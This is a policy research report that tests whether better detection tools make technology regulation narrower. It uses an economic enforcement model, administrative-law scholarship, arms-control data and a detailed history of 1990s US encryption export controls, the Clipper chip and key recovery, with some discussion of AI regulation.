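# Does better detection make technology rules narrower? Evidence from encryption policy and AI regulation

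## The claim and how it can be tested

Many technologies have harmful and legitimate uses that look alike from outside. Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, protects bank transfers and also hides criminal plans. A language model that drafts marketing copy can also draft fraudulent emails. A government that wants to reduce the harm can write a targeted rule, which restricts only the harmful uses, users or products, or a blanket rule, which covers a whole class of them, including harmless ones. A common claim in technology policy is that governments fall back on blanket prohibitions when they cannot tell harmful uses from harmless ones, and that better detection tools would let them write narrower rules.

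Researchers are developing tests of what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do, audits of the companies that build them, and methods for tracing AI-made text and images. If better detection makes rules narrower, funding these tools should lead to narrower laws as well as better information. This claim is causal, but its proponents mostly offer it as a reason to fund research. Governments were arguing over encryption long before they turned to AI, and that record, together with the first years of AI regulation, provides some evidence for testing the claim.

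### Who makes the claim

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early version of this claim about AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI, as they already track inflation or road traffic. Officials would test products on the market for bias and robustness, follow progress on research benchmarks and record cases of harm. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without this capacity, companies would deploy systems that harm other people, and governments would lack the tools to respond. Governments would fall further behind industry in their knowledge of AI until some deployment surprised policymakers and led to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Meanwhile, private firms would pay for measurement schemes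 that suited their commercial interests.

This forecast is more complicated than "ignorance produces bans", because there is too little regulation at first and bad regulation comes only after a shock. A hurried law can be "imprecise" by being too broad or, just as easily, by being too narrow and missing the harm.

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that the ability to assess AI systems matters because it reveals capabilities and risks, "allowing for more targeted governance intervention". They offer this as a reason for research and cite no law that became narrower after an assessment tool improved.

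Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that rules aimed at chip makers and cloud providers are blunt because those firms are far removed from the eventual use. Rules aimed at the businesses that deploy AI, or at its users, can restrict one use and leave the rest alone, but they require someone to monitor and evaluate specific uses, which may be impractical at scale. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a commentary on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, similarly suggests that AI providers could look for anomalous use and check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, since that is where misuse occurs.

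In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* made a related argument, warning that delay could bring "knee-jerk regulation" instead of narrowly targeted rules. This argument attributes broad rules to haste after a delay, rather than to poor detection. A government with excellent detection tools could still legislate in a panic after an accident. If haste makes rules broad, their breadth should depend more on crises than on the quality of detection tools.

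Facial recognition shows why the claim needs checking. Whittlestone and Clark cite it as an area where good measurement exists. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of more than a hundred systems. Yet Curl and Rozenshtein note that some American cities went on to ban government use of the technology altogether, including Minneapolis in 2021. People who object to being watched by an accurate system may still want a ban however well demographic error is measured, so better detection of one harm need not narrow a rule that people want because of another.

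### Missing violations and mistaking them

A detection tool's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it finds, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Both matter, because a tool that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but can't separate violations from harmless cases.

Low sensitivity makes any rule hard to enforce. If inspectors find one violation in fifty, a targeted rule deters few people, and a ban does little better unless the banned thing is easier to detect than its misuse. Heavier penalties are a poor substitute for better detection because the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out.

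A high false positive rate causes a different problem. The authorities can see the technology in use but cannot tell which uses are harmful, so they must choose between restricting everything and restricting nothing. The claim about narrower rules therefore depends on distinguishability, which is how easily an outside observer can tell harmful uses of a technology from legitimate ones. An improvement in sensitivity alone may even lead to broader rules. For example, a scanner that reliably spots encrypted traffic without revealing anything about its contents helps enforce a ban on encryption but not a rule against criminal messages.

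Governments often get around the problem by writing the rule around a proxy, a feature that is easier to measure than the harm itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that AI proposals so often refer to computing power because regulators can detect and count it in ways they cannot with a model's capabilities. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cautions that a cap on training computation may not capture the goal of preventing harmful capabilities. A proxy rule can be much narrower than a ban and still cover harmless cases while missing dangerous ones.

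A tool's test results may also not hold in ordinary use. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that so few people evaluate AI systems after release that there is little evidence on whether pre-release checks stay accurate. A legislature may therefore be relying on a worse tool than it thinks.

### Restricting everyone and searching everyone

The word "blanket" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A rule can restrict many people, or it can require the authorities to search many people to enforce it. Sunday closing laws restrict every liquor shop but require almost no searching, since any passer-by can see that a shop is open. A ban on sending child abuse images restricts almost no one's lawful conduct, but enforcing it in private messages may mean scanning everyone's messages and wrongly flagging some lawful ones.

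In this report, a "blanket rule" is a broad restriction, and a "blanket search" is an inspection that reaches everyone. A cheap automated scanner can make it possible to forbid only the harmful messages, but it has to inspect every message to find them. In that case, better detection narrows the rule but widens the search. Whether people are freer as a result depends on which burden they mind more, which we can't learn by counting prohibited acts.

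### A model of the choice between a ban and a finer rule

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) formalize the claim in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, although their subject was not technology. They wanted to explain why governments so often limit or forbid an activity when economists would advise taxing it. In the Sunday liquor example, a special tax would let the customers who care most about buying on a Sunday pay extra to do so. But a shopkeeper can record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through the books to prove it. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past the shop, and neighbours can report a breach without knowing anything about the accounts.

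In the model an enforcer, who may be an official or a private complainant, gains A from proving a violation. Proof in court costs c under either rule. Finding a breach of the ban costs nothing, because any firm still operating is in breach. The tax is the finer rule: it lets a firm continue if its activity is worth more than the harm. Finding a breach of it costs a further K, because the enforcer has to work out which of the operating firms have not paid. The outcome depends on the size of A:

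- If A is less than c, nobody enforces either rule, and every firm operates.
- If A lies between c and K + c, the ban is enforceable and the finer rule is not. The ban is then the best enforceable rule.
- If A is greater than K + c, the finer rule is enforceable too, and it is the better choice.

Suppose 30% of firms gain 10 from operating, the rest gain 1, and each operating firm causes harm of 5. With no rule, every firm operates, and welfare per firm is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 − 5 = −1.3. Under a ban, no firm operates and welfare is 0. Under a properly enforced tax of 5, the firms that gain only 1 shut down and the others keep operating, so welfare per firm is 0.3 × (10 − 5) = 1.5.

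Now let A = 5 and c = 2. If K = 6, finding and proving an unpaid tax costs 8, which is more than the enforcer stands to gain. The tax is therefore unenforceable, and the government does best to ban. If a better tool cuts K to 2, the total cost drops to 4, the tax becomes enforceable, and welfare rises from 0 to 1.5. The firms and the harm are unchanged, so the lower cost of detection alone shifts the best rule from a blanket ban to a targeted tax.

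Enforcement in this more favorable case is far from complete. Enforcers will investigate only if enough firms cheat to cover the cost of investigating, so in equilibrium a fraction K/(A − c) of the operating firms, here two-thirds, evade the tax. (Glaeser and Shleifer's working paper, *A Case for Quantity Regulation*, describes this fraction as the firms that pay, but the equation behind it fits only the firms that cheat.) A targeted rule can still work with a detector that misses many violations. It works here because investigations are frequent enough to make the expected fine equal to the tax, and a firm that gains only 1 will not run that risk.

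The result changes if the legitimate uses are more common. Raise the share of valuable firms from 30% to 60% and leave everything else alone:

| Share of firms that gain 10 | No rule | Ban | Finer rule, if enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0 | 3.0 |

With no rule, welfare is now 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 − 5 = +1.4, which is better than under a ban. This holds whenever the valuable share is above four-ninths, about 44%. In that range, a government that cannot enforce a targeted rule should leave the industry alone, so poor detection predicts no rule instead of a ban. A cut in K then moves the government from no rule to a targeted one, so better detection leads to more regulation.

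Glaeser and Shleifer exclude this case by assuming that an industry in which everyone operates is worse than no industry at all. That may be reasonable for the kinds of pollution they had in mind, but it is the assumption most open to doubt for encryption or general-purpose AI, where most use is harmless and much of it is valuable.

The assumption that breaches of a ban cost nothing to find is also less plausible for software. Enforcers can see an open shop from the street, but they have to search for an encryption program on a private computer. That search costs money, so a ban may not be the cheap alternative that the model supposes. The model also assumes that investigators never accuse an innocent firm, but Glaeser and Shleifer warn that lowering c and K encourages enforcers to bring illegitimate cases and makes false convictions more likely. A tool that makes accusations cheaper but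 no more accurate is therefore not the kind of improvement the claim requires.

### What precise rules cost

A government that can tell cases apart may still decide that the effort is not worth it. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, explains that more detailed laws take more effort to write, understand and apply, but improve behaviour by fitting the sanction to the harm. Detail is often worth having when private parties have to acquire the information, because only people with something at stake will learn it. A driver who never carries hazardous cargo, for example, can ignore the rules about hazardous routes. When the state has to acquire the information and finds it expensive to tell acts apart, it must spend money on every case, including the many in which the distinction changes nobody's conduct. Kaplow concludes that a more detailed rule may or may not be desirable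 in that situation. Self-reporting can help when the regulated parties know much more than the government does, as most AI developers do.

Kaplow adds that if courts or officials assign acts to legal categories largely at random, people will behave much as if the law drew no distinction. A targeted rule enforced with an unreliable detector can therefore work like a blanket rule, so measuring a rule's breadth means looking at its enforcement as well as its wording.

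The best worked example comes from aviation, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983). The paper distinguishes three qualities of a rule. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the outcomes the policymaker wanted. In 1959 the US Federal Aviation Administration barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting commercial airliners, though it conceded that its data identified no age at which flying became hazardous. The rule was almost perfectly transparent but not very congruent, since it grounded healthy pilots along with failing ones. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" would have fit the policy's purpose better but led to constant argument. Tables of eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours might have sorted pilots accurately, but they would have been hard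 to apply.

The pilots' union fought the rule in the courts and then in Congress, which ordered a medical study. In 1981 the study panel reported that it had found no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other specific age. But it had also found no test, medical or simulated, that predicted loss of function well enough to replace age, and it recommended keeping the rule. Diver observes that tests of many physiological functions and the understanding of what flying demands had both improved a great deal since 1959, but that nobody had found a better predictor than age for some of the intellectual and psychological functions. The number of pilots reaching 60 had grown to between 500 and 1,000 a year, which raised both the waste from grounding healthy pilots and the cost of judging each one individually. Diver thought that even a modest saving in hearings justified keeping the rule.

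This partly supports the claim. The rule stayed blunt because no tool beat the proxy. But two decades of partial progress in testing did not narrow it, which suggests that a tool must pass some threshold before it affects the law. The model also has a threshold. Cutting K from 6 to 4 leaves the cost of enforcement at 6, which is still above A, so the ban stays.

Diver's study of bank charters suggests another way for regulators to be selective. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, received about 120 applications a year in the 1970s and decided them under vague criteria. Because the cases were few and the decisions were centralised, case-by-case judgment could substitute for a precise rule. A regulator that deals with a handful of AI developers is closer to the Comptroller's position than one that deals with millions of users.

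### When monitoring itself does damage

Arms control offers the most systematic evidence on distinguishability. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study why states manage to limit some weapons and not others, given that nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart. They define distinguishability as how easily the military use can be told apart from the civilian one. They add a second variable, integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. States need more intrusive monitoring to catch cheating when distinguishability is low. High integration makes that monitoring more dangerous, because inspectors who come to check one weapon can learn about many other things.

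Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies. Some changed character over time, so the dataset has 29 episodes.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, both with agreements (such as long-range missiles from the 1970s) | 16 episodes, many with agreements, and inspections limited or absent (such as warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, 3 with agreements (such as nuclear material, with intrusive inspections) | 5 episodes, 1 agreement, the poorly verified Biological Weapons Convention |

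Long-range rockets illustrate the mechanism. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the missiles stood in hardened silos while the space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. In space, however, civilian and military uses became harder to distinguish. Once a civilian spacecraft could dock with a satellite, either to repair it or to sabotage it, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

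Other scholars credit better reconnaissance satellites for the missile agreements. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had changed, independently of the satellites. This disagreement matters for any test of the claim, because when a rule narrows after harmful uses become easier to recognise, a new detection tool may have played no part.

Technologies in Vaynman and Volpe's worst category also end up with no rule more often than with a ban, as the model would predict for a technology with many valuable uses. This evidence has limits for domestic law, because a treaty, unlike a statute, needs the consent of the parties it binds. Vaynman and Volpe also assigned the high and low scores themselves, from case studies. They left out communications, cryptographic technology and semiconductors because they did not count these as weapons, so the dataset provides no direct evidence about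 encryption. Most of the technologies they excluded would have scored as hard to distinguish and widely used, with no treaty limiting them. Including them would have made the theory look better supported than it is, since states had little reason to limit them in the first place. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the worst category, and they suggest that states try to govern behaviour instead of possession.

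### Rival explanations

A rule that narrowed after a detection tool improved is, by itself, weak evidence for the claim. So is a broad rule that existed alongside a poor tool. Testing the claim means asking, for each case, what the available tool could distinguish, how broad the rule was, whether the rule changed when the tool did, and what else could explain the result.

Interest-group pressure is the usual alternative explanation. Economists have long argued that established firms favour quantity limits because limits keep newcomers out. Glaeser and Shleifer answer that this cannot explain Sunday closing or hunting seasons, which affect everyone in the market equally, but it may well explain other rules. Industries also lobby for exemptions, so a narrower rule may be the result of lobbying. If a rule changes when the lobbying changes, and not when detection tools do, detection probably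 had little effect on the rule.

Distrust of the enforcer can keep a rule broad even when detection is good. Inspectors take bribes, and officials whose rewards depend on what they collect may pursue people too eagerly. A bright-line rule gives them less discretion and lets their superiors check their work. A more accurate detector would not reassure a legislature that distrusts the people using it. Opponents' arguments can help distinguish this distrust from doubts about accuracy, since some object to the tool's errors and others to who would operate it.

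Sometimes a government declines to use an effective tool because of its harmful side effects. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that monitoring built into AI chips could increase state surveillance and suppress legitimate activity, and Reuel and colleagues raise the same concern. The arms control inspections that states refused are another example. In such cases, the law stays broad or absent even though the technology can distinguish harmful uses from others.

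A ban can also have symbolic value by showing that the community condemns an activity or that the government has responded to alarm about it. Glaeser and Shleifer doubt that moral condemnation explains most quantity limits, because governments permit pollution and hunting up to a point. That explanation remains plausible for conduct that people regard as wrong at any level. Keeping a ban after a narrower rule has become enforceable would suggest a symbolic motive, as would passing a ban and then making little effort to enforce it.

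## Encryption in the 1990s: export limits and key escrow

Cryptographers call a readable message plaintext and its encrypted form ciphertext. The key that turns one into the other is a string of bits, each a one or a zero. If the cipher is well designed, the best an eavesdropper can do is try one key after another until readable text comes out. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so key length is a measure of strength.

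In the early 1990s the US government let companies export only weak encryption, with a few exceptions. By the end of 2000 it had removed most of these limits. In between, it tried to introduce a tool that would let police read a suspect's messages while everyone else used strong encryption. If better detection makes rules narrower, the government should have relaxed the limits after some improvement in what officials could read or tell apart.

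### Why the rule used key length

Ciphertext from a good cipher looks like random noise, whether the message underneath is a payroll or a ransom demand. The equipment gives little away either. As Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out, an office computer encrypts in much the same way for a general as for a banker, and a system that can protect a billion-dollar transfer can also protect a top-secret message. Regulators can separate hunting rifles from artillery by calibre, but no level of cipher strength suits civilians and not soldiers. (Diffie was a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Both authors worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from freer exports.)

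An eavesdropper could still see that a message was encrypted, which was a useful clue while few people used encryption. Interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. An agency can record every encrypted message when they are rare, but once ordinary businesses encrypt their traffic, even weakly, the recordings fill the agency's disks and encryption becomes worthless as a clue. As legitimate use spread, the messages an agency wanted therefore became harder to distinguish from the rest, even where the ciphers stayed the same.

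After the Second World War, almost all buyers of cryptography were governments and armed forces, and US law classed it as a munition. The State Department had to approve each export for a named product and a named customer, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Approval took weeks or months, and manufacturers who sold through dealers often did not know the final customer. For goods with both civilian and military uses, such as aircraft, the Commerce Department considered whether foreign suppliers would make the sale if Americans could not. The munitions law had no such test, so it forbade any export that officials judged imprudent, even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

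In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, agreed that products using one of two approved ciphers with keys of 40 bits or fewer would get quick export approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the State Department did not allow general exports with longer keys, but it made exceptions for banks and for foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

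Officials could exempt banks because an export licence names the customer. They could not tell a bank's ciphertext from a drug trafficker's, but they already had a way to write a narrower rule based on who was buying, without reading any messages.

American law did not limit the encryption that people could use or sell at home, but the export limit affected them anyway. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive to build and had to work with the weaker one. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written from a pro-encryption position, describes how Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate foreign versions with the encryption weakened or removed. Many smaller firms could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to everyone. Diffie and Landau think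 that by this time officials valued the export rules at least as much for their effect at home as abroad.

### What 40, 56 and 128 bits mean for an attacker

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could try them all in about a month. The Congressional Research Service reports that in January 1997 a 40-bit key was broken in 3.5 hours.

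The main civilian cipher of the period was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977 with a 56-bit key. Breaking a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work as breaking a 40-bit key. At the speed that broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours, it would have taken about 26 years. Attackers could shorten that time by adding machines, and before the end of the decade a network of nearly 100,000 PCs broke a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

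The table applies each attack's speed to a search of every key at all three key lengths. On average, an attacker will find the right key about halfway through such a search.

| Key length | Possible keys | At the speed of the 3.5-hour attack | At the speed of the 22-hour attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 3.5 hours | 1.2 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 26 years | 22 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^23 years | 1.2 × 10^19 years |

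Trying every possible 128-bit key on machines like these would take longer than the age of the universe, which is about 14 billion years. Customers abroad came to expect 128-bit keys, partly because software with long keys cost no more to build or run than software with short ones.

Key length is an odd proxy because it measures how much computing power an eavesdropper needs, which is unrelated to what the user intends. A 40-bit limit suited an agency with far more computing power than anyone else. As computers became cheaper, the same limit also exposed customers to thieves and competitors, so the rule harmed legitimate users more even though its wording had not changed.

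### The Clipper chip

The government's alternative to weak encryption was key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key for government use. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, writes that in 1992 his employer, AT&T, announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed a chip with the first version of key escrow. AT&T recalled the original device and replaced it with one that contained the chip, and the government agreed to buy a large number at more than $1,000 each.

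The White House announced the chip, known as Clipper, in April 1993. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip had its own serial number and its own secret "unit key". The government split the unit key into two shares. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, held one share and the Treasury Department held the other, so neither could reconstruct the key alone.
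2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key. They encrypted the conversation with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret.
3. Each chip also sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted under the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data so that the receiver can detect tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field under a "family key" that all the chips shared.
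4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if the test failed.
5. Police with a warrant recorded the call along with the field. They opened the field with the family key, read the serial number and asked both agencies for their shares. The shares together gave the unit key, which unlocked the session key, which unlocked the conversation.

Clipper could not identify criminal calls, so police first had to suspect someone and persuade a judge. But it was supposed to provide lawful access without weakening the cipher for everyone. Lawful access is the ability of police or intelligence agencies, with legal authority, to read communications or stored data. In return, the government offered to let companies export strong encryption if it contained the access field. This was close to a practical example of better detection making a rule narrower, because officials would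 replace a general limit on encryption strength with a tool that let them decrypt calls only when they had legal grounds.

Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know what prevented a user from encrypting with Skipjack without sending a working access field. He experimented on a sample card, lent by the NSA, that used a related chip. The chip rejected a field with a single altered bit and a genuine field copied from an earlier session. But the checksum had only 16 bits, so a random 128-bit string had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A user could have the chip test random strings until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real field. The receiving chip would decrypt the call as usual, but police who decrypted the field would find nothing they could use.

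NIST replied in a June 1994 statement, which Ferguson circulated on a mailing list as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994). It accepted that the search needed 65,536 tries on average and would take less than an hour. NIST argued that this was too slow for setting up a phone call and that the designers had understood the weakness from the start. Communications engineers had at first opposed any checksum, because a noisy line could corrupt the field and block a legitimate call. They agreed to one only if the field stayed within 128 bits, which left 16 bits for the checksum after the session key and serial number. A 32-bit checksum would have made the search 65,536 times longer, turning an hour into about seven years.

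NIST also conceded that anyone who wanted to evade the police would choose something simpler than Blaze's method, such as a phone without the chip or a second layer of encryption. Clipper's sensitivity was therefore lowest among the people it was meant to catch. At a 1994 hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would use a code if the government held the keys.

Key escrow depended on everyone using it, so the obvious way to make it work was to ban the alternatives. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 report in which the FBI argued for prohibiting cryptography that police could not decrypt in real time. Better police access can therefore create pressure for a broader rule.

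Blaze's paper probably mattered less to Clipper's failure than Kehl and colleagues suggest when they call it the "final death blow". Opposition was already overwhelming. Only two of the 320 public comments NIST had received on the scheme were favourable, and a March 1994 poll found that 80% of Americans opposed it. None of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed named Blaze's discovery as the decisive reason escrow failed, and the government pursued the idea for three more years. Blaze himself thinks the scheme would have failed even with a stronger checksum, because it needed an expensive chip when software could encrypt for almost nothing, and because a central store of keys would attract thieves.

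### Key recovery and the attempt at a domestic ban

The next version dropped the chip and let private companies hold the keys. Officials now called it key recovery, because the term "escrow" had become unpopular. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years, after a single government review, if they promised to develop products with key recovery. Licences would last six months at a time, and a firm that made no progress could lose its licence. After the two years, the limit for products without key recovery would return to 40 bits. Products that already had key recovery faced no limit on key length. The same autumn, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list and gave the Commerce Department control of its export.

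More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop key recovery, though it is unclear how many meant to deliver it. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security and a member of the alliance, attacked the policy in the *New York Times* in September 1997.

By then the policy had run into a technical objection. In May 1997 almost a dozen cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group with industry funding, had brought them together. They set aside civil liberties and asked whether a system could meet law enforcement's requirements at all. As Kehl and colleagues report, they concluded that such a system would be "enormously complex" to build, "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field",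 and would make encryption less secure and more expensive for every user. Ordinary encryption lets two people communicate without trusting anyone else. Any form of escrow adds a third party who holds many people's keys, so a thief who breaks into that store can read all their messages.

The paper was a forecast, since nobody had built such a system on a national scale, but it still changed the debate. Jim Dempsey, who worked at the Center, told Jarvis and Martin that after the paper, officials could no longer simply ask the public to trust their technical judgement.

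According to the Congressional Research Service, law enforcement officials conceded that strong encryption without key recovery was already on sale, but thought few people used it. They argued that if the government slowed its spread, later generations of products with key recovery would displace it. They also argued that businesses would want spare keys in case they lost their own. This was plausible for stored files but much less so for phone calls and messages in transit, because a person who loses the key can repeat the call or resend the message.

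The researchers estimated how much security everyone would lose with key recovery, while the police described the evidence they would lose without it. Even a policymaker who fully accepted the risk paper could have thought key recovery worth the loss of security. But the police had little data on how much evidence they were losing. According to Blaze, the annual federal report on wiretaps began to count cases in which encryption blocked the evidence only in 2002. The report covering 2010 listed 3,194 wiretaps, of which six encountered encryption and none failed because of it. These figures are only partly reassuring, since police may not bother to tap a line they expect to be unreadable, and the count leaves out seized devices, such as the locked phones disputed after 2014.

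In September 1997, supporters of the police in the House of Representatives tried to make key recovery an obligation rather than part of a bargain. They proposed an amendment to the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, a bill to loosen export controls and protect the right to use encryption. The amendment would have reversed the bill's purpose by requiring new encryption products sold in the United States to give police access to plaintext. The result would have been a blanket rule covering every unescrowed product, at home as well as abroad. The House Commerce Committee voted the amendment down, and the requirement never became law.

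American proposals were generally more extreme than American law. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) describes a 1998 chart by three policy scholars in which proposed controls swung widely in both directions, while actual domestic controls stayed flat and export controls slowly eased. A history that relied on the proposals would exaggerate how close the United States came to a ban.

### The limits come off

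In September 1998 the government let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, and it allowed stronger encryption for selected industries, including health care and electronic commerce. It already allowed this for banks and other financial institutions, according to a summary accompanying the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998). Companies could also export products with key recovery to 42 countries for use in networks and email, though not to munitions manufacturers.

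Three months later the United States still seemed committed to controlling key length. It persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only if its keys were 64 bits or shorter.

On 16 September 1999, the government dropped almost all export limits based on key length. Under the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), companies could export encryption of any strength to businesses and individuals after a technical review, and could sell retail products to any buyer, including foreign governments. They still needed a licence to sell other products to governments, could not export to seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, and had to report exports of anything above 64 bits. The rules took effect in January 2000.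 That July, after the European Union had freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, the United States dropped the licence requirement for exports to the same countries.

The new rules distinguished exports by customer and type of product. Diffie and Landau note that the definition of "retail" excluded products meant to protect large communications systems, because national communications systems are the main target of American interception. For intelligence purposes, the rule was targeted and relied on the same kind of information as the old bank exception. Almost no restrictions remained for police purposes, because an exporter can tell a foreign ministry from a shop but cannot tell which of a million retail buyers is a criminal. The ability to tell customers apart helps explain which restrictions survived, but not why the others ended in 1999, since officials had been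 able to identify customers all along.

France reached a similar result, although unlike the United States it had restricted the use of encryption at home. A 1996 law let people use strong encryption if an approved third party held their keys, which was a version of the domestic escrow rule that American police wanted. France also supported the American proposals at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that anyone would be free to use keys of up to 128 bits. A 2004 law removed the remaining limits on use.

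Diffie and Landau attribute Europe's change of course to fear of American spying. Reports about Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies, led many Europeans to suspect that it collected commercial secrets. Governments from permissive Denmark to restrictive France then agreed that their citizens needed protection from it. Because this account covers Europe as a whole and comes from two American critics of export controls, it is weaker evidence about French motives than the interviews and official statements are about American ones. Still, it suggests a change in which threat mattered most. Encryption hid a French firm's messages from both the French police and the NSA, and hiding them from the NSA had begun to look more valuable.

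The comparison does not fit easily with the claim that better detection makes rules narrower. Police in France, Denmark and the United States faced the same unreadable ciphertext, yet France restricted domestic use, Denmark had no controls, and the United States restricted exports but not domestic use. Legal powers explain the American policy better. Diffie and Landau describe laws on domestic use as politically infeasible, whereas officials could tighten existing export controls without asking Congress.

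### Why the United States gave way

Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven participants to find out what ended the escrow policy, which they date to late 1997. The interviewees included former officials of the NSA and the Commerce Department, company lobbyists and privacy campaigners. Most thought the most important factor was industry's warning that foreign customers would refuse American products if the US government could read their communications. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Only one interviewee, a technical director at the NSA, thought industry had little influence. The sample is small and the interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, but the agreement between former opponents makes their account somewhat more credible.

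It is unclear whether the warning was correct. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody examined it closely. American firms might, for instance, have sold products in Turkey with the keys held there. The best-known estimate of the damage, from the Economic Strategy Institute in 1998, put the loss to the US economy at $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, mostly from indirect effects that are hard to check. The warning could change policy without being correct, and officials had no market research of their own to set against it.

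Industry's case against the export limits was persuasive largely because encryption was also available abroad. The Software Publishers Association counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found more than 800, from 35 countries. At least 167 of these products used strong encryption. Philip Zimmermann's free email program, Pretty Good Privacy, had also reached users abroad soon after its release in 1991, despite the export rules. The counts include products that hardly anyone bought, and several interviewees remembered Zimmermann's program as too difficult for ordinary people. Even so, limits on American exports did less each year to keep strong encryption from those who wanted it. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, also recalled thinking that if foreigners were going to buy strong encryption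 anyway, it was better for the government that they bought an American product it knew something about.

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, had reached similar conclusions. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen members received security clearances, so officials could not easily dismiss the panel as uninformed. The panel found that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the drawbacks. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, that companies be able to export DES easily, and that the government relax other export controls gradually without abolishing them. It considered escrow unproven and advised officials to experiment with it before promoting it.

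Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect of the report on policy. Gore described his October 1996 offer as broadly consistent with the report, but the offer tied 56-bit exports to technology that the panel had advised against promoting. The report probably mattered more as an authoritative source for members of Congress and companies to cite. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, remembered it as very influential in Washington for that reason.

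Congress appears to have determined when the White House finally relaxed the export limits. Jarvis and Martin's interviewees gave Congress little credit, but they were explaining the end of escrow in 1997, when it was deadlocked. By 1999 the SAFE bill had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House. Five committees had approved it, though in contradictory versions, and it was heading for a vote when the White House announced rules with a similar effect. Diffie and Landau read this as a tactical surrender, because a statute would have taken the decision away from the executive, while a regulation left it able to tighten the rules again. They also note that Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley.

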